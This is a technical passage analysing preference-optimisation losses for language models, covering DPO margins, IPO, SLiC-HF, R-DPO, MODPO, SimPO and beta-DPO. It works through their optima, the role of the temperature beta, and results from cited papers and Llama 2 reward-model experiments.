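*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies the hinge to the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, without a reference policy. It sets δ to 1, so the gradient becomes zero once the winner is 2.7 times as probable as the loser. In the worked pair, the difference starts at −2, where the hinge gives its full gradient. By the end, the difference is +2 and the pair adds nothing to the gradient.

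Training continues after a pair's hinge loss reaches zero because SLiC-HF adds a second term, −λ log π_θ(y_ref | x), which keeps raising the probability of a target text y_ref. This term is meant to keep the model near its starting point, and its target is either a human-written example or the best of the model's own samples. If the resulting updates bring a pair's log-probability gap back below δ, the hinge contributes to the gradient again.

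Zhao and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. Training directly on human preference pairs raised the model's win rate against human-written summaries from 45% to 83%, as judged by a separate ranking model. The hinge loss gives no gradient on pairs that already meet the margin, but this does not necessarily stop the model from drifting. The summaries kept getting longer as the loss fell, so Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose a checkpoint from before the growth became severe.

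### Pulling a large gap back

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) proposes IPO to stop the reward gap from growing without limit. If every recorded judgement of a pair favours the same response, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when the reward gap is infinite. DPO's optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however large β is. This always happens when each pair has only one rater, even if 20% of raters would have disagreed. Adding a margin does not solve the problem, because the shifted logistic loss still has no minimum.

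IPO's target comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target for the log-ratio gap is 1/τ when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. If h is the gap with the winner first, the average of the two squared errors, ½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²], is lowest halfway between the two targets, at h = 1/(2τ). A larger τ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference.

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with three possible responses, a, b and c, and one recorded comparison for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. Starting from equal probabilities, DPO ended up choosing a every time, regardless of the strength of the penalty, while IPO kept some probability on b and c when τ was large. This toy problem had three parameters and was trained for 18,000 steps, so it shows the policy each loss eventually produces, but not how close an ordinary language-model run would get to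 it.

When h is above the target, IPO's gradient reverses direction, lowering the winner's log-probability and raising the loser's. In the worked pair, h is 4. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training would raise h a little, but with τ = 0.5 the target is 1, so training would lower it most of the way to zero.

A fixed stopping point can leave the loser more probable than the winner. Chen and colleagues rewrite IPO's target in terms of the trained model's probabilities. The winner's log-probability minus the loser's should equal the same difference under the reference policy, plus 1/(2τ). For the worked pair with τ = 0.5, the target is −2 + 1, or −1, so an IPO loss of zero would leave the loser 2.7 times as probable as the winner. The logistic loss, with or without a margin, would keep increasing the difference beyond −1.

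### Does the shape of the loss matter in practice?

In Meng and colleagues' experiments, DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than IPO and SLiC-HF in all four model settings. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the rates were 40.3% for DPO, 35.6% for IPO and 26.9% for SLiC-HF. But SLiC-HF also lacks a reference policy and has an extra loss term, so these results do not isolate the effect of the hinge.

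*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares all three loss shapes more cleanly by applying them to the same quantity, βh. It also describes how strongly each loss holds the policy near the reference early in training, using the ratio of the loss's curvature to its slope at a gap of zero. This ratio is 1 for the squared loss and 0.5 for plain logistic DPO. Applying the paper's formula to a logistic loss with margin m gives σ(−m), which is 0.27 when m is 1. By this measure, a margin of 1 nearly halves how strongly DPO's loss holds the policy near the reference early in training.

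Tang and colleagues then trained summarisation models with these and three other losses at many values of β, and scored them with a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The losses reached similar peak quality at similar distances from the start, but the best β was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. In a second test, another language model judged 2,000 summaries. The losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

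## Does a margin change which response the implicit reward ranks higher?

An offset tied to the two responses can reverse the order of their implicit rewards. A constant margin tied to the label keeps the order of any two responses considered alone, but widens the gap between their implicit rewards. Both results hold at the minimum of the loss when data is unlimited, many judges have compared each pair, and the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Most real datasets have one label per pair, which changes the answer.

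Suppose a share p of judges prefers response A to response B, and let Δ be A's implicit reward minus B's, whichever one a particular judge picks. The average plain DPO loss on this pair is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

The slope of the expected loss is σ(Δ) − p, so the minimum is where σ(Δ) = p, which gives Δ = log [p / (1 − p)]. The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds that a judge prefers A to B. It is 1.10 if 75% of judges prefer A, and 0.20 if 55% do. If the judges follow a Bradley-Terry model with true rewards r*, the log-odds equal r*(A) − r*(B), and the implicit reward ranks every pair as the majority does.

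### An offset tied to the responses

Let the margin be m = g(y_w) − g(y_l), where g is any score for a response, and write G for g(A) − g(B). When a judge picks A, the loss is −log σ(Δ − G). When a judge picks B, the gap and the margin both change sign, so the loss is −log σ(−(Δ − G)). The average is the plain DPO loss with Δ − G in place of Δ, and it reaches its minimum when Δ − G equals the true gap:

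Δ = [r*(A) + g(A)] − [r*(B) + g(B)].

The fitted gap is the true gap plus the offset. The resulting policy is the best one for the reward r* + g, so π(y | x) is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^((r*(x, y) + g(x, y))/β).

A margin against A therefore raises A's reward, because training settles only when A's lead covers both the true lead and the margin. If G is negative and larger in size than A's true lead, the order reverses. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that, for any function g, some policy can still reproduce every Bradley-Terry preference, but it is a different policy from the one plain DPO would find.

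### R-DPO's length penalty

R-DPO uses such an offset to discourage long answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the reward r(x, y) − α|y|, which subtracts α for each token in the response. Here g is −α|y|, so the penalty in the reward becomes a bonus for length inside the loss. The bonus accounts for part of the judges' preference, so the policy's own reward has to account only for the rest.

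In the worked pair, the winner has 30 tokens and the loser 20. If 60% of judges prefer the winner, its true lead is 0.41. With α = 0.01, the fitted lead falls to 0.31. With α = 0.05, it falls to about −0.1, so the implicit reward ranks the shorter response higher although most judges prefer the longer one. Park and colleagues used α = 0.01 for dialogue and α = 0.05 for summaries of Reddit posts. In another test on summaries, they tried values as high as 0.5, at which ten extra tokens would reverse the ranking even if 99% of judges preferred the longer response.

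In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, but plain DPO produced answers about twice as long. The penalty in R-DPO kept answers much closer in length to the starting model's. At the same β, it made no statistically significant difference to win rates judged by GPT-4. Plain DPO could also produce shorter answers with a β of 0.5, but R-DPO runs that matched this length at a lower β had higher win rates, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

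### Several objectives at once

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, changes the order of responses on purpose. Suppose a developer wants a policy for the combined reward w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_harm, where r_help measures helpfulness, r_harm measures harmlessness and w is the weight on helpfulness. The developer first trains a harmlessness reward model, then trains the policy on helpfulness comparisons with the loss

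−log σ( (β/w) h − ((1 − w)/w) · [r_harm(y_w) − r_harm(y_l)] ).

This is DPO with temperature β/w and g = ((1 − w)/w) · r_harm. Putting both into the formula for the optimal policy gives an exponent of

(r_help + ((1 − w)/w) · r_harm) / (β/w) = (w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_harm) / β,

which is the intended combination.

For example, suppose A scores 1 higher than B on helpfulness and 2 lower on harmlessness, and each has a weight of 0.5. When judges compare only helpfulness, 73% pick A. But the combined reward and the trained policy's βh both put A 0.5 below B.

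Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model. They generated the labels with two existing reward models so that they could score the results against the true objectives. Across the range of weights, MODPO traded helpfulness against harmlessness at least as well as reinforcement learning on the combined reward, and it took 4.0 GPU-hours per model compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning.

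The method also works when the labels carry no information. If judges choose at random, the log-odds are 0 and the fitted gap is G, so the policy becomes optimal for g alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a question-answering model this way on scores for relevance, factuality and completeness. They randomised the preference labels so that only the offset guided training.

### An offset proportional to the reward

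If the offset is proportional to the reward that generated the labels, g = αr*, the exponent becomes (1 + α)r*/β. Plain DPO with a temperature of β/(1 + α) has the same optimal policy. For example, β = 0.1 and α = 1 give the same optimal policy as plain DPO with β = 0.05. For any positive α, the implicit reward ranks the responses in the same order as without the offset, and every gap between them grows by a factor of 1 + α.

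With unlimited data, then, such an offset gives the policy no information beyond what the labels provide. It can still matter when data is limited, since a score difference is more informative than a single yes-or-no label.

ODPO comes close to this case. Amini and colleagues set the offset to α times a function of the score difference, so the offset is proportional to the score difference if that function is the difference itself. They mostly used the logarithm, which is not response-tied because it is undefined for negative differences. In their movie-review test, raising α from 0 to 1 tended to increase both reward and divergence from the starting model, as lowering β typically does.

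### The reference policy is already an offset

Plain DPO has an offset of this kind built in. Separating the trained model's probabilities from the reference policy's gives

βh = β[log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)] − β[log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)].

If we define a response's reward as β log π_θ, without the reference policy, the second bracket is a response-tied offset with g = β log π_ref. The general result then gives a policy proportional to e^((r* + β log π_ref)/β), which simplifies to DPO's usual optimum, π_ref · e^(r*/β).

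In the worked pair, the loser's log-probability under the reference policy is 2 higher than the winner's, so at β = 0.1 the offset is −0.2. If 60% of judges prefer the winner, the winner's fitted lead in β log π_θ is 0.41 − 0.2, or about 0.2, so the winner ends up more probable. If the loser's reference log-probability were instead 20 higher, the offset would be −2 and the winner's fitted lead about −1.6. The winner would still have the higher implicit reward, but the loser would remain far more probable, even with perfect training on unlimited data.

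SimPO replaces the reference term with a constant, γ. At its optimum, the response the majority prefers has the higher average log-probability per token, regardless of which response the starting model favoured. IPO keeps the reference term and adds a constant, which may be too small to outweigh that term.

In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference policy, and γ as what remains of the reference term. This explains the missing reference policy but not the constant, because a uniform policy gives both responses the same probability, which would make the offset 0. More generally, the difference between two responses' scores changes sign when their labels are swapped, so a constant difference could only be 0. Wu and colleagues reply that winning responses have been selected for their higher scores. That is true, but it ties the constant to the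 label rather than to any reference policy.

### A constant margin tied to the label

When a positive constant m counts against whichever response wins, the average loss is

−p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m).

The margin no longer changes sign with the label, so it cannot be absorbed into Δ. Setting the slope to zero gives

p · σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) · σ(m + Δ).

Let o = p/(1 − p) be the odds that A beats B, and let a = e^(−m). Dividing and writing out the logistic functions gives o = (1 + a·e^Δ) / (1 + a·e^(−Δ)). This is a quadratic equation in e^Δ, and its positive solution is

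e^Δ = [(o − 1) + √((o − 1)² + 4a²o)] / (2a).

If o is 1, the right-hand side is 1 and the gap Δ is 0, as it should be for an evenly matched pair. If o is above 1, Δ is positive, because at Δ = 0 every label has the same gradient weight, σ(m), and the larger group of judges therefore determines which way Δ moves. Tang and colleagues cite a theorem that any smooth convex loss with a negative slope at zero has its minimum on the majority's side. The margin loss meets these conditions for every m.

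The size of the gap does change:

| Judges who prefer A | Fitted gap, m = 0 | Fitted gap, m = 1 | Share implied by σ(Δ), m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 59% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 96% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 99.6% |

The margin stretches the gap unevenly. For nearly even pairs, it multiplies the gap by about (1 + e^m)/2, which is 1.86 when m is 1. For lopsided pairs, it adds about m to the gap. Lowering β would instead multiply every log-ratio gap h by the same factor, so no β exactly reproduces a constant margin.

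Rao and Kupper's model of ties does not justify the wider gaps either. If judges had a perception threshold of 1 and the data excluded their ties, a 75% share of the remaining votes would imply a true gap of 0.76. Plain DPO would already overestimate this gap at 1.10, and the margin loss would raise the estimate to 1.78.

### When the stretched gaps have to fit together

A reward gives each response one number, so the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a set of gaps can come from a reward only if the gaps around every triangle of responses, A to B, B to C and C back to A, add up to zero. A larger network does not remove this restriction, which comes from using one number per response.

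Suppose 75% of judges prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry model fits these shares exactly, and without a margin the implicit reward gaps are 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20. With m = 1, the gaps that minimise the loss for each pair separately are 1.78, 1.78 and 3.10. The first two add up to 3.56, so no reward can produce all three. If each pair appears equally often, the total loss is lowest at gaps of 1.67, 1.67 and 3.34. The order is unchanged, but the model no longer fits the judges' preferences exactly.

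With other patterns of comparison, even the order can change. Take four responses and only three kinds of comparison:

- 92% of judges prefer A to C.
- 75% prefer B to D.
- 75% prefer D to C.

Plain DPO places A 2.44 above C and B 2.20 above C, which correctly implies that 56% of judges would prefer A to B. With m = 1, A's lead over C grows to 3.37. B's lead is the sum of two gaps, and the margin widens each to 1.78, so B is now 3.56 above C and ranks above A. A constant margin preserves the order of two responses that judges compare directly and in isolation, but it may change the order of responses that are linked through comparisons with others.

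Plain DPO has a similar weakness when its own assumptions fail. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if no reward matches the judges, the plain loss finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, weighting each pair by how often it appears, so the choice of comparisons affects which model it finds. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows the same effect when users want different things. In its example, raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

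A policy that cannot represent every distribution can also rank responses in the wrong order. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, which can make the first response more probable only by making the second less probable. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO increases the first response's probability to fit them. The policy then favours the first response over the better second response, and its average reward is lower than before training. The example's labels all come from a Bradley-Terry model, and its loss has no margin.

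### Labels that never conflict

Azar and colleagues object that when every recorded judge prefers A, DPO's best gap is infinite. A constant margin does not change this, and neither does a response-tied offset, because adding a finite G to an infinite gap leaves it infinite. Given enough training on such a pair, even R-DPO would therefore rank a longer winner above a shorter loser.

The margin still affects how quickly the gap grows. If a single pair's gap starts at 0 and widens at a rate equal to its gradient weight, σ(m − Δ), it reaches 5 after 152 units of training time without a margin and after 59 with m = 1. Park and colleagues similarly describe R-DPO's offset as a separate learning rate for each pair that is higher when the winner is the shorter response.

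Most real datasets hold a single label for each pair, so the loss on any one pair has no finite optimum. Meng and colleagues built their data for instruction-tuned models by sampling five responses to each prompt and pairing the ones that a ranking model scored highest and lowest. In Amini and colleagues' movie-review and toxicity tests, the response with the better score was always labelled as preferred. A fixed scorer ranks a pair the same way every time, so more labels from it would not create a finite optimum. Wills and colleagues exclude preferences with probability 0 or 1 from their main results because these have no finite optimum, and leave them to future work.

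However, what a language model learns from one pair also affects how it ranks others. Suppose detailed answers win on 60% of prompts and brief ones on the other 40%, and the model cannot tell the two groups of prompts apart. Pairs from the first group then raise the implicit reward for detail, and pairs from the second lower it. Until the model memorises individual pairs, at least, the effect is much the same as if 60% of judges had preferred detail on every prompt. The unlimited-data results are therefore a better guide to features that many pairs share than to any one pair.

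R-DPO's results fit this account, since its penalty kept answers shorter on new prompts. By the same reasoning, a constant margin should preserve the direction of a shared preference but exaggerate its size, and weak preferences should grow the most in proportion. If longer answers won 55% of otherwise equal comparisons, a margin of 1 would nearly double the implicit reward gap between longer and shorter answers, from 0.20 to 0.37.

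## What does the temperature β do once there is a margin?

In plain DPO, β controls how quickly the training signal on a pair fades as the log-ratio gap h grows. With a fixed margin m in the loss, β also determines how large h must be to reach the margin. Changing β while keeping m fixed therefore changes both how quickly the signal fades and the gap needed to reach the margin.

### Penalty strength and slope

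β first appears in DPO's derivation as the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy that Rafailov and colleagues derive is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), so a true reward lead of 1.10, at which 75% of judges prefer the better response, becomes a log-ratio gap of 1.10/β. This is 11 at β = 0.1 and 2.2 at β = 0.5.

When each pair has a single label, the loss has no minimum in h, whatever the value of β. β still changes the slope of −log σ(βh). The gradient weight σ(−βh) falls to 0.1 when βh reaches 2.2, which happens at h = 22 for β = 0.1 and at h = 4.4 for β = 0.5. Because the gradient on each pair shrinks at a smaller h, a higher β still tends to keep the model closer to the reference policy in a run of ordinary length.

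### The margin in log-ratio units

Taking β out of the bracket gives

βh − m = β(h − m/β).

A margin of m in reward units therefore sets a target of m/β for the log-ratio gap h. With m = 1 and β = 0.1, the target is h = 10, so training must multiply the winner's probability relative to the loser's by about 22,000 (e^10) to reach it. At β = 0.5, the target is h = 2 and the factor is about 7.4 (e^2).

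The worked pair ends with h = 4. At β = 0.5 the target is 2, so the pair is well past it and has a gradient weight of 0.269. At β = 0.1 the target is 10, so the pair is less than halfway there and has a weight of 0.646. The loser's log-probability under the reference policy was 2 higher than the winner's, so reaching a target of 2 only makes the two responses equally probable, while reaching a target of 10 makes the winner about 3,000 times as probable as the loser.

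*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes a higher β as more conservative. With a fixed margin, this is because the target is lower and the gradient shrinks faster as h grows.

The reference policy's built-in offset, by contrast, equals β times that policy's log-probability gap, so dividing by β always gives back the same gap, which is −2 in the worked pair. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho objects to tying the offset to β in this way. Cho argues that two reference policies that rank every pair in the same order should lead to roughly the same solution, even if one has gaps twice as wide, but in DPO they do not. Cho proposes a separate coefficient for the reference term. Setting it to half of β would shrink the worked pair's offset, after division by β, from −2 to −1. This is equivalent to running DPO with a flatter reference policy, proportional to the square root of π_ref.

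### Holding the margin or the ratio fixed

Suppose a developer starts with β = 0.1 and m = 1, then raises β to 0.5 to keep the model closer to the reference policy. The developer can keep m at 1, or raise it to 5 so that m/β stays at 10. For a pair on which 75% of many judges agree, the gaps that minimise the loss are:

| Setting | β | m | Target m/β | Fitted h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 17.8 |
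| Margin held fixed | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Ratio held fixed | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 11.4 |

With m fixed, β still works as a penalty, because the loss depends only on βh and m. Multiplying β by five therefore divides every fitted h by five, just as in plain DPO. With m/β fixed at 10, the same change reduces h by only about a third, and when the majority is only 55%, it increases h from 3.7 to 7.0. As β rises further, h approaches 10 whatever the size of the majority, because the loss approaches a hinge with its corner at 10. Fixing the ratio makes the target easier to interpret, but β then does much less to keep the model near its starting point.

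Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) face a similar choice in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, where they learn a scale q between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt to allow for noisier judgements on some prompts. Dividing only the reward gap by q gives βh/q − m and moves the target to qm/β. Dividing the whole expression gives (βh − m)/q, which leaves the target at m/β and changes only the slope. With β = 0.1, m = 1 and q = 2, the target is 20 in the first case and 10 in the second.

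The better placement of q depends on what the margin measures. If it measures a difference in reward, noise should not change the target, but if it measures a lead relative to the noise, a noisier prompt needs a larger lead. Khorasani and colleagues added length normalisation to the version that keeps the target. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a reward model as judge, the result had win rates of 68% and 65% against plain DPO on two sets of prompts. That comparison changes the margin, the prompt scale and the treatment of length together, so it cannot show which placement of q is better.

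### SimPO's targets per token

SimPO's reward is β times the average log-probability per token, so γ/β is a target for the winner's average minus the loser's. A target of 0.5 means that the geometric mean of the winner's token probabilities should be e^0.5, or 1.65, times the loser's. The ranges that Meng and colleagues recommend, 2.0 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for γ, allow targets from 0.2 to 0.75, or probability ratios from 1.2 to 2.1.

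The settings they actually used vary more widely:

| Model | β | γ | γ/β | Per-token probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, later version | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.35 |

Both Mistral values of γ lie just outside the recommended range. Between the two Llama-3-Instruct rows, γ more than doubles, from 1.4 to 3, but the target falls by almost half because β quadruples, so γ by itself can be misleading. The later version had a much higher length-controlled win rate, 53.7% against 44.7%, but it also learned from pairs that a stronger reward model had labelled, and Meng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the better labels.

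The values of β in DPO and SimPO are not comparable, because DPO sums log-probabilities over the response and SimPO averages them. For two responses of 20 tokens each, a SimPO target of 0.5 per token adds up to 10, which equals DPO's target when m = 1 and β = 0.1. For two responses of 400 tokens each, it adds up to 200, while DPO's target is still 10.

### Which pairs gain from a higher β

The size of the gradient with respect to h is βσ(m − βh). β appears twice, once as a multiplier and once inside the logistic function, and the two effects pull in opposite directions when h is positive. With m = 1:

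| Log-ratio gap h | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (misranked) | 0.088 | 0.499 |
| 0 | 0.073 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| 20 (well separated) | 0.027 | 0.00006 |

Raising β strengthens the gradient on the misranked pair and nearly eliminates it on the well-separated one. A small increase in β strengthens the gradient if the reward gap is below 1.57 with this margin, or below 1.28 without one, and weakens it if the gap is larger.

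Adam does not cancel the change in the relative sizes of the pairs' gradients. At β = 0.1, the gradient for the pair with h = 10 is 57% as large as the gradient for the pair with h = −10. At β = 0.5, it is less than 2% as large.

*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in SimPO as a filter that removes pairs the model already separates well. With no margin and a per-token gap of 0.5, the gradient falls from 0.38 at β = 5 to 0.07 at β = 10.

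They set γ aside here, but it has a large effect on which pairs the filter removes. With γ = 3 and β = 10, the gradient at the same gap of 0.5 is 1.19, about 18 times its value without a margin. The gradient starts to fade around a gap of γ/β, and it fades more abruptly when β is larger.

### Close pairs and far-apart pairs

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the best β depends on the data, using close and far-apart pairs of replies. The close pairs came from Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 dialogues, in which people had chosen between two replies from an assistant. For the far-apart pairs, they kept the preferred reply and replaced the other with one from a fine-tuned model of 2.8 billion parameters. They trained with plain DPO, then had GPT-4 compare the model's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset.

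Fan and colleagues tabulate the resulting win rates as follows (the text of *β-DPO* gives the first as 42%):

| Training pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Far apart | 7% | 28% | 31% |

Wu, Xie and colleagues suggest that close pairs are informative enough to justify the large updates that a low β allows, while a low β on far-apart pairs leads to overfitting. Fan and colleagues offer their filter as the explanation. On far-apart data, they argue, a high β concentrates training on misordered pairs and drops the easy ones. This explanation fits SimPO better than these DPO runs, because every pair in DPO starts with a gap of 0 and becomes easy only through training.

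The two datasets also differ in where the losing responses come from. In the far-apart data, they all come from the same small model, so the policy can lower its loss by learning to recognise that model's writing, which may have little to do with what makes a reply good. A higher β would limit how far the policy moves in that direction. The experiment shows that the best β can depend heavily on the dataset, but not that the gap in quality is the reason.

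Their method, β-DPO, adjusts β for each batch of training pairs:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α(M̄ − M₀)].

Here M̄ is the batch's average reward gap, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, β₀ is usually 0.1, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and β₀ = 0.1, β is 0.15 for a batch whose average gap is 1 above the running average and 0.05 for a batch 1 below it. The method also drops 20% of each batch, mostly pairs whose gaps are far from the running average.

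On the Anthropic dialogues, adjusting β raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 51.5% to 55.2%, and adding the filter, which discards unusual pairs, raised it to 57.1%. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, adjusting β raised the win rate only from 42.8% to 43.5%, and adding the filter raised it to 48.7%, so much of the smaller model's gain depends on the filter.

Setting a separate β for every pair worked badly. On a mixture with 40% far-apart pairs, plain DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the batch version 34.9% and the per-pair version 16.8%. Wu, Xie and colleagues blame outliers, which push β to extremes. With α = 0.5, for example, a pair whose gap is 2 below the average gets a β of 0. If the gap is even lower, β turns negative, and training would favour the losing response unless the code sets a minimum β.

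They also applied the method to SimPO, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0% for Llama 3 and from 28.5% to 30.5% for Mistral. If γ stays constant, varying β changes the target γ/β as well as the slope. A batch with wide gaps gets a higher β and therefore a lower target, so the improvement could come from either change.

### Does the best γ depend on the data?

Fan and colleagues then varied γ, using SimPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They followed the pattern from *β-DPO* and chose a low β for close pairs and a high one for far-apart pairs. The table adds the target γ/β in brackets after each win rate:

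| Training pairs | β | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 2 | 3.2% (3.0) | 46.9% (1.5) | 49.5% (0.5) |
| Far apart | 10 | 31.5% (0.6) | 30.7% (0.3) | 30.2% (0.1) |

They conclude that γ should match the gaps already present in the data, and that pairs of similar responses need a smaller γ, partly because such responses share many tokens that don't need to be separated.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of data type, because β also differs between the rows. At every γ, the target for close pairs is five times the target for far-apart pairs. The setting that failed had a target of 3, which requires the winner's typical token to be 20 times as probable as the loser's. Even a model that was certain of every token in the winner would have to give the loser's typical token a probability of 5% or less. The highest target for far-apart pairs is only 0.6.

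The failed setting also weights pairs almost equally. With β = 2 and γ = 6, every pair with a per-token gap between −0.5 and 0.5 has a gradient weight above 0.99. Removing DPO's weighting can make a model degenerate, and the same may have happened here. With β = 10 and γ = 6, the weight still falls from nearly 1 at a gap of −0.5 to 0.73 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 1.

Both rows are therefore compatible with a simpler explanation, that a target near 0.5 is reasonable for either kind of data and a target of 3 ruins training on both. They do not rule out Fan and colleagues' preferred explanation. Running the far-apart pairs at β = 2 with the same three values of γ would help distinguish the two explanations.

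The theory in the ξ-DPO paper also favours comparing settings by the ratio γ/β. It equates γ with β times the reference policy's per-token gap between winner and loser, so the data would determine γ/β, and γ would have to grow with β. The paper acknowledges that changing β changes the effective strength of a fixed γ, and its method replaces both settings with a single ratio from which β cancels.

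### β, drift and win rate

Meng and colleagues varied β for both DPO and SimPO on Mistral-Base and estimated each model's KL divergence from its starting point. They used held-out winning responses for the estimate, whereas the KL penalty in DPO's derivation averages over the policy's own responses. Raising β reduced the divergence for both methods, and more strongly for DPO at high values.

SimPO's loss contains no reference policy, so β cannot act as a KL penalty. The gradient fading faster can explain the reduction. If γ stayed the same across these runs, the lower target γ/β may also contribute. With γ = 1.6, raising β from 2 to 10 cuts the target from 0.8 to 0.16.

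In this setting, a smaller β could give a higher length-controlled win rate even though the model diverged further from its starting point. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying strictly close to a weak reference model may not be worthwhile. Before preference training, Mistral-Base won 8.4% of comparisons and Llama-3-Instruct won 26.0%. For Llama-3-Instruct, they found that a large β such as 10 worked better. Two models are too few to establish that the best β depends on the strength of the reference model, but the Llama-3-Instruct result shows that the recommended range of 2.0 to 2.5 is not always best.

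A positive margin and a lower β can both move a model further from its starting point, so when losses are compared at a single β, one can look better only because it moved the model further. Amini and colleagues avoided this in their movie-review test by training with 14 values of β, from 0.1 to 5, and plotting reward against KL divergence. Results varied considerably for β below 1 and were close together for β between 1 and 5. This would be expected if h scales with 1/β, which falls from 10 to 1 as β rises from 0.1 to 1, but only from 1 to 0.2 as β rises from 1 to 5. Runs with an offset made up 66% of those with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence when the dataset had 7,500 pairs, and all of them when it had 5,000 or 10,000.

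## Should the margin reflect how much better the winning response is?

A constant margin is the same whether the winning response is slightly better or far better. ODPO sets each pair's margin from grades or scores, but these can also be used to weight the pair or to set a target for the reward gap. Developers first tested the idea of varying the margin on separate reward models.

### Graded margins in Llama 2's reward model

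Meta tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model for Llama 2. The small set subtracted 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". The large set subtracted 3, 2, 1 and 0. Accuracy on held-out pairs, by grade, was:

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
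|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Both sets of margins helped most on the clearest pairs, and both raised the average by about half a point. Tripling the margins added another 0.3 points on the clearest pairs but lost 0.7 on pairs labelled unsure.

The margins also split the test responses into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, more sharply with the large margins. This fits the earlier result that a label-tied margin adds about its own size to the gap on a lopsided pair. Graded margins therefore add the most where the gap was already widest.

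Accuracy does not measure this change because it depends only on the order of the scores. The reinforcement-learning stage also depends on their size, and Meta's developers warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a shift. Increasing every score gap by half has the same effect on the best policy as cutting β by a third.

For Llama 3, Meta kept the reward-model loss but removed the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew. Part of the reason may be a trend seen in Llama 2's data. As the model improved, its responses became harder to tell apart, and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" grades rose from batch to batch. Both sets of margins are 0 for that grade, so the term would affect a shrinking share of pairs.

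### A weight instead of a margin

The grade can also go outside the logarithm. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared both placements on the same data. Between three and five annotators judged most pairs and graded the winner as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). After cleaning, 7,118 pairs remained. With m as the grade and Δ as the difference between the reward model's two scores, the three losses were:

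- Plain: −log σ(Δ)
- Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- Weighted: −m log σ(Δ)

Under the weighted loss, a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared in the dataset three times.

The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in which a reward model should give the better response the higher score. Wang and colleagues trained from two starting points, with these overall scores:

| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Weighted |
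|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model, first trained to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Although the first row shows a tie, the margin raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8. In the second row, the model already scored 93.0 before training on any preference pairs, so only the weighted loss improved on its starting score.

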